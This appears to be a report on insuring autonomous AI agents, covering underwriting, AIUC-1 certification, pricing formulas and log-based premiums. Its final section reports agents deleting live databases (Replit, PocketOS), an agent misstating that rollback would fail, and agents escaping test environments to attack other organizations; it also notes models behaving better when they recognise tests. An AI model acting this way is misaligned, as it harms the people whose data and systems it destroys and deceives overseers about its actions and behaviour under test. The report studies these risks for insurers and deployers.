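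This is adverse selection rather than moral hazard, because firms have changed only whether they buy insurance, not how they run their agents. The insurer ends up covering the agents that work alone and has no influence over the rest. Even if the careful firms stayed insured, a uniform price would not reward their restraint.

Trout and colleagues think the danger is high for AI agents because deployers know much more about their agents than insurers do. They describe two voice agents that handle financial advice and look alike on paper, although only one has robust filters and proper human oversight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different companies' AI models. The models were similar in age and ability, but the results varied widely, apparently because their safeguards differed.

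Adverse selection requires customers who know how risky they are, and many deployers may not know. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In another, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. The gap suggests that many underwriters are guessing, although "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and some insurers may have picked better customers.

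### What underwriters ask about an agent

Trout and colleagues propose a long list of questions for applicants. The table gives the main ones, with a judgement of whether each answer measures autonomy and how an insurer could check it.

| Question | Measures autonomy? | How an insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent recommend actions or execute them? | Yes | Inspect its access settings |
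| How much do people review its work? | Yes | Read approval records and count how often reviewers overrule it |
| Which tools can it use, and within what limits? | Yes | Inspect permissions and test them |
| How open-ended is its task? | Partly | Compare its instructions with a sample of its work |
| Does the firm log its actions? | No | Ask for the logs |
| Can the firm undo its actions? | Partly | Watch a trial rollback |
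| Who manages AI risk, and do they understand it? | No | Interview them |

Human review is the hardest of these to verify, because approval records don't show whether the clerk read the invoices. If the agent errs once in 20,000 invoices, even a careful clerk will approve almost all of them, so a clerk who never overrules the agent isn't necessarily careless. The insurer could have the firm plant some wrong invoices and count how many the clerk catches. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar method for groups of agents, chaos testing, in which testers deliberately introduce faults to see whether the system keeps them from spreading.

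Other measures of autonomy don't depend on anyone's attention. In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It suggests tracking the largest transaction an agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, and how long the firm would take to detect and stop a mistake. Multiplying these gives a rough ceiling on the loss. If the invoice agent can pay up to $30,000 at a time, makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day, and could go wrong for a full day before anyone noticed, the ceiling is $12 million. With a limit of $5,000 per payment and an alarm that lets the firm stop the agent within an hour, the ceiling is $250,000. An insurer can inspect the payment limit directly and test the alarm with a drill.

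Insurers can't just reuse the checks they know from cyber insurance. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton reports her finding that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. Her sample covers many kinds of harm besides agent errors, and she judged the cases herself. Still, her explanation applies directly to agents: multi-factor authentication can establish who logged in, but not whether an agent's decision was correct or within its authority.

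### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to have outsiders check how carefully companies deploy AI agents. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describes 51 requirements and 130 narrower controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate and uses it to market its agents.

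Certification usually takes four to eight weeks and has four stages:

1. AIUC and the company decide what to certify and look for gaps in its safeguards, policies and documents.
2. The company fills the gaps. According to Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, AIUC's staff help with this.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its working environment. It tries, for example, to make the agent invent facts, leak data, or use a tool in an unsafe way.
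4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says this includes the production code, configuration and logs.

AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews all the controls again each year.

The two best-known alternatives concern the organization rather than the agent. ISO 42001 is a certifiable standard for how a company manages AI, including its policies, documents and leadership reviews. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certificate. Either could show an insurer that a company takes AI risk seriously, but not whether the company's refund agent obeys its spending limit.

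One advantage of ISO 42001 is that independent accreditors assess the bodies that certify companies to it, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. BSI, the British standards body, has published an international standard for the bodies that certify to ISO 42001.

AIUC-1 requires companies to have outside experts test their agents' use of tools at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The testers check whether the agent takes unauthorized actions, reaches restricted information, or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

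But AIUC-1 lets the company decide what its agent may do. AIUC's filing describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, and lists the requirements to flag risky outputs for human review and to let people intervene in real time as optional. Suppose one retailer's agent needs a manager's approval for refunds above $50, while another's can refund up to $5,000 by itself. Both could pass, provided each agent keeps to its own limit. An insurer that gave every certified agent the same discount would reward companies for keeping agents within their limits, but not for setting stricter ones.

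### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs' agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories before the company got its policy. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness, but it did not publish how many tests the agents failed, how many tests each category contained, what counted as a failure, or whether the results affected the premium. Limebear says certification produces pass and fail rates for each category, so an insurer may have seen figures that the public has not.

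Even a perfect score would leave much uncertainty about an agent's failure rate. If an agent with failure rate *p* takes *n* independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ *3/n*, so an agent that passes every test probably has a failure rate below *3/n*. For 5,835 tests, that is about one in 1,900. If the tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417, and a perfect score in one category would only suggest a rate below about one in 140. Showing that the invoice agent errs no more than once in 20,000 payments would take about 60,000 tests without a failure.

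*AIUC-1 Explained*, from Mindgard, which sells AI testing tools, points out that the scenarios in the real tests include many variations of the same attack, so a thousand passes may amount to far fewer independent results. But most ordinary tasks are easier than a test designed to make the agent fail, so each pass is stronger evidence for an insurer than a pass on an ordinary task would be.

That difficulty makes it hard to forecast claims from the results. An agent compromised by 2% of attacks will cause few losses if attackers rarely reach it and many if it reads email from strangers all day. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to use two kinds of test. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, shows how bad a failure could be. Performance evaluations on realistic work estimate how often the agent fails under normal conditions. Performance evaluations matter more for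 an agent that pays invoices.

Nobody has published evidence that an agent's score on either kind of test predicts its insurance claims. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from early audits which controls reduce losses and which tests are most predictive, which implies that insurers don't know yet.

Trout and colleagues' model for what could follow is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores US communities from 0 to 105.5 on factors such as water supply and firefighters' training. Property insurers use the scores to set premiums. Trout and colleagues say premium discounts exist because such schedules work, but the figure they give is an estimate that adopting updated building codes brings $11 in benefits for every $1 of cost. That is a good argument for the codes, but it doesn't show how well the scores separate towns that will have expensive fires from towns that won't.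 Fire insurers can at least check this against decades of claims, which insurers of AI agents don't have.

### Reading the agent's logs

An insurer could also watch an agent at work, as Harbor, a start-up that launched in October 2026, plans to do. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), its software first finds every AI agent a company runs, which helps because a company can't declare agents it doesn't know about. It then measures each agent's risk, checks every decision against the company's rules, and blocks those that break them. Harbor measures the risk again when an agent's model, tools or data change, and it insures the remaining risk.

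Harbor argues that an insurer that pays for losses has every reason to measure risk rigorously. How strong that argument is depends on how much of each loss Harbor bears, and its $10 million in funding wouldn't cover many large claims. Harbor enforces the rules its customer sets, so it wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to pay refunds of any size. But it would know that the agent had no refund limit and could charge for that risk, while an insurer relying on a yearly questionnaire might not know.

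Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also partner with cloud companies and with the developers of the underlying AI models, which already hold much of the data insurers want. A developer could report which version of a model a customer uses, whether its content filters are on, and how often the agent does something consequential, such as moving money or running code. It could also report whether the agent's work is drifting, say from basic customer support into financial advice. The most useful records for judging autonomy would show whether the agent stops for human approval when it should.

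But a model developer may not see the approval. If the agent drafts a payment and a clerk releases it in the bank's software, the developer sees only the draft. The deployer would have to supply the rest of the record, but its logs may contain clients' data or evidence that could help someone sue it.

AIUC prefers records of what the agent read, which tools it called with what results, which permissions it used, and who approved or overrode its actions. It advises against relying on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. This is good advice for insurers too. If an agent sends $30,000 to the wrong account, its explanation is much less useful than a record of where it got the account number.

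Trout and colleagues draw their evidence that monitoring pays off from the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The quartile with the lowest loss ratios has averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They conclude that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences.

As with the German insurers, luck could explain some of this, since any quarter of insurers chosen for low loss ratios will beat the average. Gaps between insurers also tend to grow when claims rise everywhere. The evidence would be more convincing if insurers that monitored closely in one year reliably had lower losses in later years. Trout and colleagues name two underwriters with low reported loss ratios and sophisticated loss control, Corvus and Beazley, but two companies are too few to show that loss control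 lowers losses.

### Who chooses the examiner

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises the most serious doubts about the certificate's independence. The company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use. Auditors compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC, an older family of security reports. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its staff also help companies prepare for certification, so it may have helped design the safeguards it tests.

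Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict that the rating agencies lacked, because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies.

How directly AIUC benefits from judging deployments accurately depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC works as a managing general agent and earns commission, while a licensed insurer bears the losses. Suppose a customer pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC keeps a commission of 20% (an invented figure), and the agent then causes a $1 million loss. AIUC has earned $20,000, and the insurer owes $1 million less the deductible. AIUC could lose a bonus tied to low claims and eventually the insurer's support, which it needs to sell policies. That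 gives AIUC a reason to judge carefully, but the consequences arrive more slowly than if it paid the claim itself. The incentive is weakest for rare failures, which may not happen until AIUC has earned years of commission.

In its filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The insurer carrying the risk could protect itself by hiring its own testers to check a sample of certified agents. If those testers found many more failures than AIUC had, the insurer could demand stricter tests or stop backing the policies.

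### What can change after the audit

An agent may change soon after its tests. AIUC says a company should reassess an agent after changes such as a new model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions, higher transaction limits, or larger-scale use. With quarterly tests, an agent could run for almost three months on a model AIUC has never tested. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test, including how long the company has to fix it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

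Retesting may not catch everything, because some models can recognize a test and behave better than they would at work. AIUC tests agents in their working environment, which should make the test harder to recognize, but thousands of attacks in a row don't look much like normal work. Insurers can check test results against logs of real work, and should trust the logs if an agent refuses every unauthorized payment in tests but attempts some in practice.

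Widening an agent's permissions is even easier than changing its model. A retailer whose agent could pay refunds of up to $500 on the day of an audit can raise the limit to $5,000 the next day by editing one setting. AIUC-1 requires companies to document which changes need approval and who gave it, so an auditor might find the edit up to a year later. Harbor's published list of changes that lead to a new measurement covers models, tools and data but doesn't mention limits or approval rules. An insurer could require customers to report such changes during the policy, but without access to the settings, it might learn of an unreported change only when a claim arrived.

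The certificate may also cover a different system from the one the deployer runs. ElevenLabs says that companies building agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. One of them, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, certified its own agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. Requiring so little work matters if small deployers are to buy this insurance. But a customer that doesn't certify its own agent has only its vendor's certificate, and AIUC itself says that such a certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

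### Data that could settle the question

Trout and colleagues want US regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they sell, the premiums they collect, and their loss ratios. Those figures would show whether AI insurance is profitable, but not whether insurers can tell a careful deployer from a careless one. To show that, insurers would have to publish claims per thousand tasks, broken down by the agent's test score when the policy began and by how much human review the agent received. They would also need to record which version of the agent was running when each loss occurred.

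An insurer wouldn't need much data to tell careful deployments from careless ones when errors are frequent. The invoice agent causes an average of five losses a year without the clerk's check and 2.5 with it. If the firms were otherwise alike, an insurer that watched about ten of each kind for a year would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The coding agent has a 4% yearly chance of disaster without approval and 1% with it, so the insurer would need to watch about 420 firms of each kind for a year to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

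Real firms differ in many ways, so the true numbers would be higher. Firms that pay for human review are probably careful about other things too, which would distort the comparison. An insurer could avoid this by offering a discount for human review to a randomly chosen half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims. It would then need still more customers, because not everyone would take the offer. No seller of AI insurance has said whether it has even 840 customers with similar agents.

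## How much more does it cost to insure a more autonomous agent?

No insurer has published what it would charge to insure the same agent with and without human approval. The size of the difference matters because a deployer won't hire a $50,000 clerk to approve the agent's actions if that saves only $5,000 on insurance. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate the difference, and older kinds of insurance show how large a discount insurers have given careful customers.

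### A pricing formula for agents

The most explicit proposal comes from Trout and colleagues, who give this formula:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. For the invoice agent, the expected loss is the same $150,000 a year as before.

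Insurers have to estimate severity, probability and exposure without much history. They can estimate severity from the cost of similar human mistakes, and probability by running the agent on realistic work and counting its failures. To measure exposure, Trout and colleagues would count the agent's requests to the underlying AI model, much as some car insurers record how their customers drive. They expect this to make insurance affordable for light users, who otherwise subsidize heavy ones. Charging by use could therefore discourage some firms from using agents more and encourage others to start.

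The other terms adjust the expected loss:

- **System specifications** covers features of the agent that go with risk, even if nobody can measure their exact effect. Trout and colleagues put autonomy here, including how much people oversee the agent.
- **Sector** makes an agent in financial services cost more than the same agent managing a shop's stock.
- **Accumulation loading** is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces losses at many customers.
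- **Profit margin** is the share of the premium that the insurer keeps as profit. The formula has no term for expenses, so the insurer has to add them here. If claims take up 60% of the premium, the divisor is 0.6.

The formula includes autonomy as a factor in the price, but Trout and colleagues don't give a value for any of the multipliers, so readers can't use it to calculate how much autonomy adds.

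Autonomy also affects the first three terms. An approval step lowers the probability of a loss, a payment limit lowers its severity, and an agent that never waits for a person can do more work, which raises exposure. An insurer could easily count the same precaution twice. If it tests the invoice agent together with its clerk, the error rate already reflects the clerk's work, so a further discount under system specifications would make the premium too low. If it tests the agent alone, it needs to give a discount but can't work out from the test how large that discount should be.

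A deployer can also lower its premium without making its agent less autonomous. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward strong technical defences, such as CaMeL. This design separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads so that a malicious email can't redirect it. A firm that earned a discount this way might have no reason to add a human check.

### Measuring agency inside the model

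Insurers might instead measure how independent the underlying model is. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest that premiums should depend on an agent's "agency", which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide it into three parts:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next;
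- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking people;
- goal persistence, or how doggedly it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail.

Boddy and Joseph would measure each part of agency by training simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to recognize it in the model's internal activity. Other researchers have used such probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph want deployers to be able to turn down each part of agency in a similar way. They argue that a probe would be harder for an agent to fool than a test of its behaviour. Under their proposal, a high-agency system in a sensitive field would cost more to insure unless its deployer added safeguards.

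This proposal is untested, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs validation across fields and types of agent. Nobody has shown that the three scores predict insurance losses, and the relationship may not be simple. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could have high persistence because it makes them reliable, so a premium that rose with persistence would penalize a useful quality.

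A more basic problem for insurers is that the scores describe the model, not the job it does. A refund agent with a $50 limit would get the same scores as one with a $5,000 limit, although the second could do far more damage. A deployer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the model's internal activity, so the developer would have to supply the scores. An insurer could use the scores alongside an agent's permissions, but not in place of them.

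### What a discount would pay for

A lower premium gives a firm a financial reason to add review only if the saving exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose the invoice agent's deployer is considering a more thorough review than the 50-cent check, one that costs $2 an invoice and catches four of the agent's five yearly errors. If claims take up 60% of the premium, the insurer would charge $250,000 without the review and $50,000 with it. The firm would save $200,000 on its premium and spend $200,000 on the review, so it would only break even, even though the premium reflects the risk perfectly.

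This doesn't mean the price is too weak, since the review prevents only $120,000 in losses and an uninsured firm wouldn't pay for it either. The premium falls by more than the losses do because, in this formula, the insurer's expenses and profit shrink along with its claims. In practice, some expenses wouldn't shrink. The premium without review includes $100,000 for expenses and profit. If $50,000 of that were fixed and the rest stayed at a fifth of the premium, the premium with review would be $100,000, and the firm would lose $50,000 a year by reviewing everything.

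The firm does better if it can tell which invoices are riskiest. Suppose four of the five errors occur in the riskiest fifth of invoices, such as large payments to new accounts. Reviewing only that fifth costs $40,000. If the reviewer still catches four in five errors, the review prevents an average of 3.2 errors a year, worth $96,000.

An insured firm benefits from this only as far as the insurer passes the savings on. A 25% discount would be worth $62,500, which is much too little to pay for reviewing everything but would cover the riskiest fifth and leave $22,500. A flat premium stays the same whatever the firm does, so no amount of review pays for itself.

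A deductible gives the firm more reason to review when the discount for review is small. If the firm pays the first $10,000 of each loss, the insurer pays out a third less in claims and the premium without review falls to about $167,000. The table shows how much the firm would then save each year by reviewing, counting both premiums and deductibles.

| | Riskiest fifth, no deductible | Riskiest fifth, $10,000 deductible | Everything, no deductible | Everything, $10,000 deductible |
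|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $40,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Saving with a flat premium | $0 | $32,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Saving with a 10% discount | $25,000 | $48,700 | $25,000 | $56,700 |
| Saving with a 25% discount | $62,500 | $73,700 | $62,500 | $81,700 |
| Saving if the premium matches the risk | $160,000 | $138,700 | $200,000 | $173,300 |

Without a deductible, the firm needs a 16% discount before reviewing the riskiest fifth of invoices pays for itself. With the deductible, it needs only about 5%, because avoiding 3.2 errors saves it $32,000. The firm saves this money even if the insurer doesn't know whether anyone reviews the invoices.

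If the premium already matches the risk, the deductible slightly weakens the firm's incentive to prevent losses. Preventing $10,000 of insured losses cuts the premium by about $16,700, but preventing $10,000 of losses that fall within the deductible saves the firm only $10,000.

Deductibles work well here because the losses are fairly small and frequent. But the coding agent's firm fears a single $1 million loss. Without a discount, it would need a deductible of about $667,000 for approval to pay for itself, and few firms would buy insurance with a deductible that high.

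### Discounts in cyber and nuclear insurance

The premium in this example falls by 80% when the firm reviews every invoice, but real discounts are much smaller. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely discount premiums by up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear premiums have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' reports. On a $250,000 premium, a 25% discount would cover the cost of reviewing 31% of the invoices, and a 40% discount would cover 50%.

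Both figures are maximum discounts for a whole set of precautions. A cyber insurer might want multi-factor authentication, software that detects intruders on individual computers, and reliable backups before giving the full 25%. A discount for human approval alone would probably be smaller.

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019), one source for the cyber figure, reports that individual underwriters set discounts case by case, usually with little checking. Of the nine UK underwriters interviewed for the paper, eight used forms that applicants filled in themselves, three used external audits, and one used on-site audits.

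Many cyber insurers may not have offered such discounts at all. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected 96 rate schedules, the documents in which insurers explain their prices to state regulators. Romanosky, who also co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues, wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many of the schedules used simple flat rates. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for security controls.

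Larger discounts also give customers more reason to lie. Panda and colleagues model an insurer that grants a discount without first checking a customer's security, audits some customers after they make a claim, and refuses to pay those who misreported their security. If the invoice agent's deployer falsely says that it reviews every payment, a 25% discount saves it $62,500, and it expects to make $150,000 in claims. The insurer would have to audit about 42% of those claims to make the lie unprofitable on average.

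With the full $200,000 discount, the insurer couldn't deter the lie even by auditing every claim, because the discount is worth more than the claims the insurer could refuse. A firm that fears a very bad year has more reason to be honest than these averages suggest. Still, to offer a discount that large, an insurer would need to check on the review during the year, for instance by reading approval records.

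Diligent firms also get smaller discounts when the insurer doubts that their reviewers read what they approve. Suppose the insurer thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer approves everything without reading it. It would then expect three errors a year, the average of five and one, and charge $150,000. That is a 40% discount, half of what a diligent firm deserves.

Trout and colleagues take the 40% figure from Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), a history of insurance at US nuclear plants. Nuclear insurers can afford to inspect the plants they cover. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners pay a yearly premium for $500 million of private liability cover per site. An engineer's visit costs very little by comparison. An insurer that covers one AI model for at most $5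 million, as Armilla's backers do, has much less to spend on inspection, so the cyber figure is probably a better guide than the nuclear one for most deployers.

### Pricing each task separately

A single yearly premium doesn't show which tasks are risky. Without review, the $250,000 premium averages $2.50 per invoice. If the insurer priced the two groups separately, each of the riskiest invoices would cost $10 to insure and each of the others about 63 cents. Reviewing a risky invoice for $2 would cut its insurance to $2, for a total of $4. Reviewing one of the others could save at most 63 cents. The firm would therefore review the risky invoices and leave the rest to the agent. It would return a risky invoice to its staff only if having the agent handle it was worth less than $4.

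Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes replacing yearly liability insurance with a charge for each action, based on how much riskier the action is than a safe alternative specified in the contract. A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), describes software that sorts actions into seven classes, including reading, destructive changes, and small and large payments. The software quotes a price for each action that has effects outside the agent, and allows the action only if enough reserve capital is left to cover it. The agent can do almost nothing of consequence when the reserve is small and gains authority as the reserve grows, so a firm that wanted a freer agent would have to set aside more money.

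### Pricing from the agent's log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tested a related method that they call trace-economic underwriting. (A trace is the log of an agent's actions.) The method prices each piece of work from the customer, the task and the log, in four steps:

1. Software sorts every action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting.
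2. It scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens, and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others. Reading a file scores zero, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1.
3. It combines the scores into one figure for the whole log, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions, and converts this into a probability of loss.
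4. It multiplies that probability by what a loss would cost this customer, after the deductible and up to the policy's limit.

Fixed rules produce these numbers, not a language model's judgement, so a customer can see why it paid what it did and dispute it.

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a live database. The estimated chance of a loss is 4.7% during the six steps in which the agent only reads, 5.9% when it edits the program, and 22.6% when it changes the database. With $29,200 at stake, the premium for the whole task is $12,324, whereas the paper assumes that an engineer's review costs $80. At those prices, a sensible firm would pay an engineer to approve the database change but not to watch the agent read.

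The exact prices aren't realistic, since few firms would accept a one-in-five chance of disaster in routine maintenance. Xu and colleagues say that insurers would have to adjust the probabilities for each kind of work. They also expect some customers to cheat by stopping the agent just before a dangerous step and restarting it with a clean log. They would price such a customer's coverage at the risk level reached in the first log.

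#### Did it price more accurately?

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer. A flat price for everyone using the same AI product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Basing the price on the customer, task and log reduced the average error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

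The simulation made this easier than it would be in real life. It gave each task a true probability of failure and generated the features of the log from that probability with some random noise, so the method was largely recovering a number the researchers had put there.

The score was much less accurate when Xu and colleagues used it to predict which tasks had failed in 5,000 logs from actual coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful one, it would identify the failure about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions did only slightly better, at about 68%. A score this weak can still help an insurer sort thousands of tasks into rough groups, but it can't justify a precise price for any one of them.

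#### Did it prevent losses?

Better pricing alone didn't prevent any losses. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 real coding logs to calculate the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks. It stayed at about $11,000 under every pricing method and fell only when some tasks were also sent for review.

| Rule for sending a task to review | Tasks reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No review, only better pricing | 0% | About $11,000 |
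| The agent uses a dangerous type of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| A panel of AI models recommends review | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| The expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule, which uses the log, cut the worst losses by 72%. The AI panel did about as well but sent more than half of the tasks to review. On these figures, a firm could get nearly all the protection of heavy review while letting its agent do four out of five tasks without review.

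For this test, Xu and colleagues attached made-up customers to logs of real agent actions and estimated what each mistake would have cost, using public incidents rather than insurance claims as a guide. They assumed that a review costs between $20 and $220, depending on the customer, and prevents a set share of the expected loss. If reviews prevent less than that, the 72% is too high.

An expert who checked 300 of the logs accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. But in the expert review, the reasoning behind the loss estimate was fully convincing in only 54% of cases and partly convincing in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare pricing methods but don't show what insurers should charge. They add that accurate prices for single tasks don't protect an insurer against very large or shared losses.

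The logs also came almost entirely from coding, and only 41 of the 1,000 had a financial firm as the made-up customer. Xu and colleagues tested the method on each type of customer after setting prices without using that type. It did worst on financial firms, which had the most to lose, reducing the error by 69%, compared with at least 93% for each of the other three types.

#### Why the agent needs a narrow role

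The method works only for an agent with a defined role, meaning one type of task, fixed permissions and plenty of similar logs to learn from. Xu and colleagues show that the number of past logs an insurer needs grows roughly in line with

*d / Δ²*

where *d* is the number of features it takes to describe a log, and *Δ* measures how much expected losses vary among customers of the same product. A narrow role keeps *d* small. An agent that can use any tool for any purpose has no such bound, so an insurer could never be sure that it had enough data.

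Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary insurance isn't suitable for agents that explore freely or set their own goals. An insurer that followed their advice would decline to cover such an agent or insist on strict caps. For a firm that needs insurance, this would restrict autonomy far more than a 25% discount would, but other firms could go without it.

### When a firm would review only the riskiest tasks

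How a firm responds to its premium depends on what the insurer rewards. Suppose the insurer gives its 25% discount only to firms that review every invoice. The invoice agent's deployer would have to spend $200,000 to save $62,500, so it would turn the offer down and review nothing. If the insurer gave the same discount for reviewing only large payments to new accounts, the deployer would accept, and the insurer could end up with a safer customer despite requiring less review.

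If the premium rose only with use, at $2.50 per invoice, the firm would stop giving the agent any work that saves less than $2.50. The agent would lose many ordinary invoices that cost only 63 cents to insure, but it would still make large payments to new accounts without review. Charging by use corrects firms' tendency to give agents too much work, but on its own it discourages safe and dangerous work equally.

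Reviewing every invoice makes sense only if each error costs at least $200,000. Once the firm reviews the riskiest fifth, reviewing the other 80,000 invoices would cost another $160,000 and prevent 0.8 errors a year.

Selective review also requires the firm to know beforehand which tasks are risky. Large payments and deletions are easy to identify, but it is much harder to predict in which ordinary conversation an agent will give a customer bad advice. If errors are spread evenly, reviewing a random fifth of the invoices costs $40,000 and prevents only $24,000 in losses. The firm would do better to improve the agent, narrow its job or accept the errors.

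A broker could measure what insurers charge for autonomy by sending each one two applications that differ in one answer, such as whether a person approves payments above $10,000. The difference between the two quotes would be the price of letting the agent make those payments alone. A third application, in which a person approves every payment, would show whether full review lowers the price further. Rate schedules could provide similar evidence, as they did for cyber insurance, but many sellers of AI cover don't have to file them.

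Interpreting the quotes would require knowing their deductibles and the firm's own cost of review. For the invoice agent, a 10% difference in price would be enough to get the riskiest fifth reviewed if the policy had a $10,000 deductible, but not if it had no deductible.

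## Do visible failures change premiums and behaviour, and for how long?

Two quotes for the same agent would show what its autonomy costs to insure today, but not whether that price changes after an agent fails publicly. Three failures between July 2025 and August 2026 drew wide attention. Software companies changed their products within days of two of them, but no insurance claim over any of the three appears to be public.

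### Replit, PocketOS and the AI laboratories

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent's messages indicated that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

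Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund "for the trouble", NDTV reported. He also announced better rollback and the separation of development databases from those customers use (SFist, 2025). SaaStr puts the announcement within 72 hours of the problems. Replit was also working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's statement about what it had done, a sensible lesson about how far to believe an agent rather than how much to let it do.

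Nine months later, on April 24, 2026, an agent from the company Cursor took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that renters arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. He says he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and that he contacted a lawyer.

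The outcome was better than the post suggested. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway, the company hosting the database, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Railway had let software delete a database immediately, while people using its website could undo a deletion for 48 hours. It has since extended the 48 hours to every deletion, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

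Crane's attitude to agents hardly changed. He told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. He called mostly for changes by vendors, such as a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway's fix doesn't restrain the agent. An agent with the same access can still delete a database, but the owner has two days to recover it.

In the third case, three companies that build the models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, each disclosed in July and August 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Anthropic's disclosure came a week after OpenAI's and concerned three organizations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Meta's came one day after it launched a coding product (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after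 Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). Claims Journal found no reported damage from these incidents.

| Failure | Who bore the cost | Claim reported? | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Lemkin in lost time, Replit in a promised refund | No | Replit separated test and live databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS, its customers and Railway, largely in staff time | No | Railway made all deletions reversible for 48 hours |
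| AI laboratories, July–August 2026 | No reported damage | No | Insurers reviewed their cyber wording |

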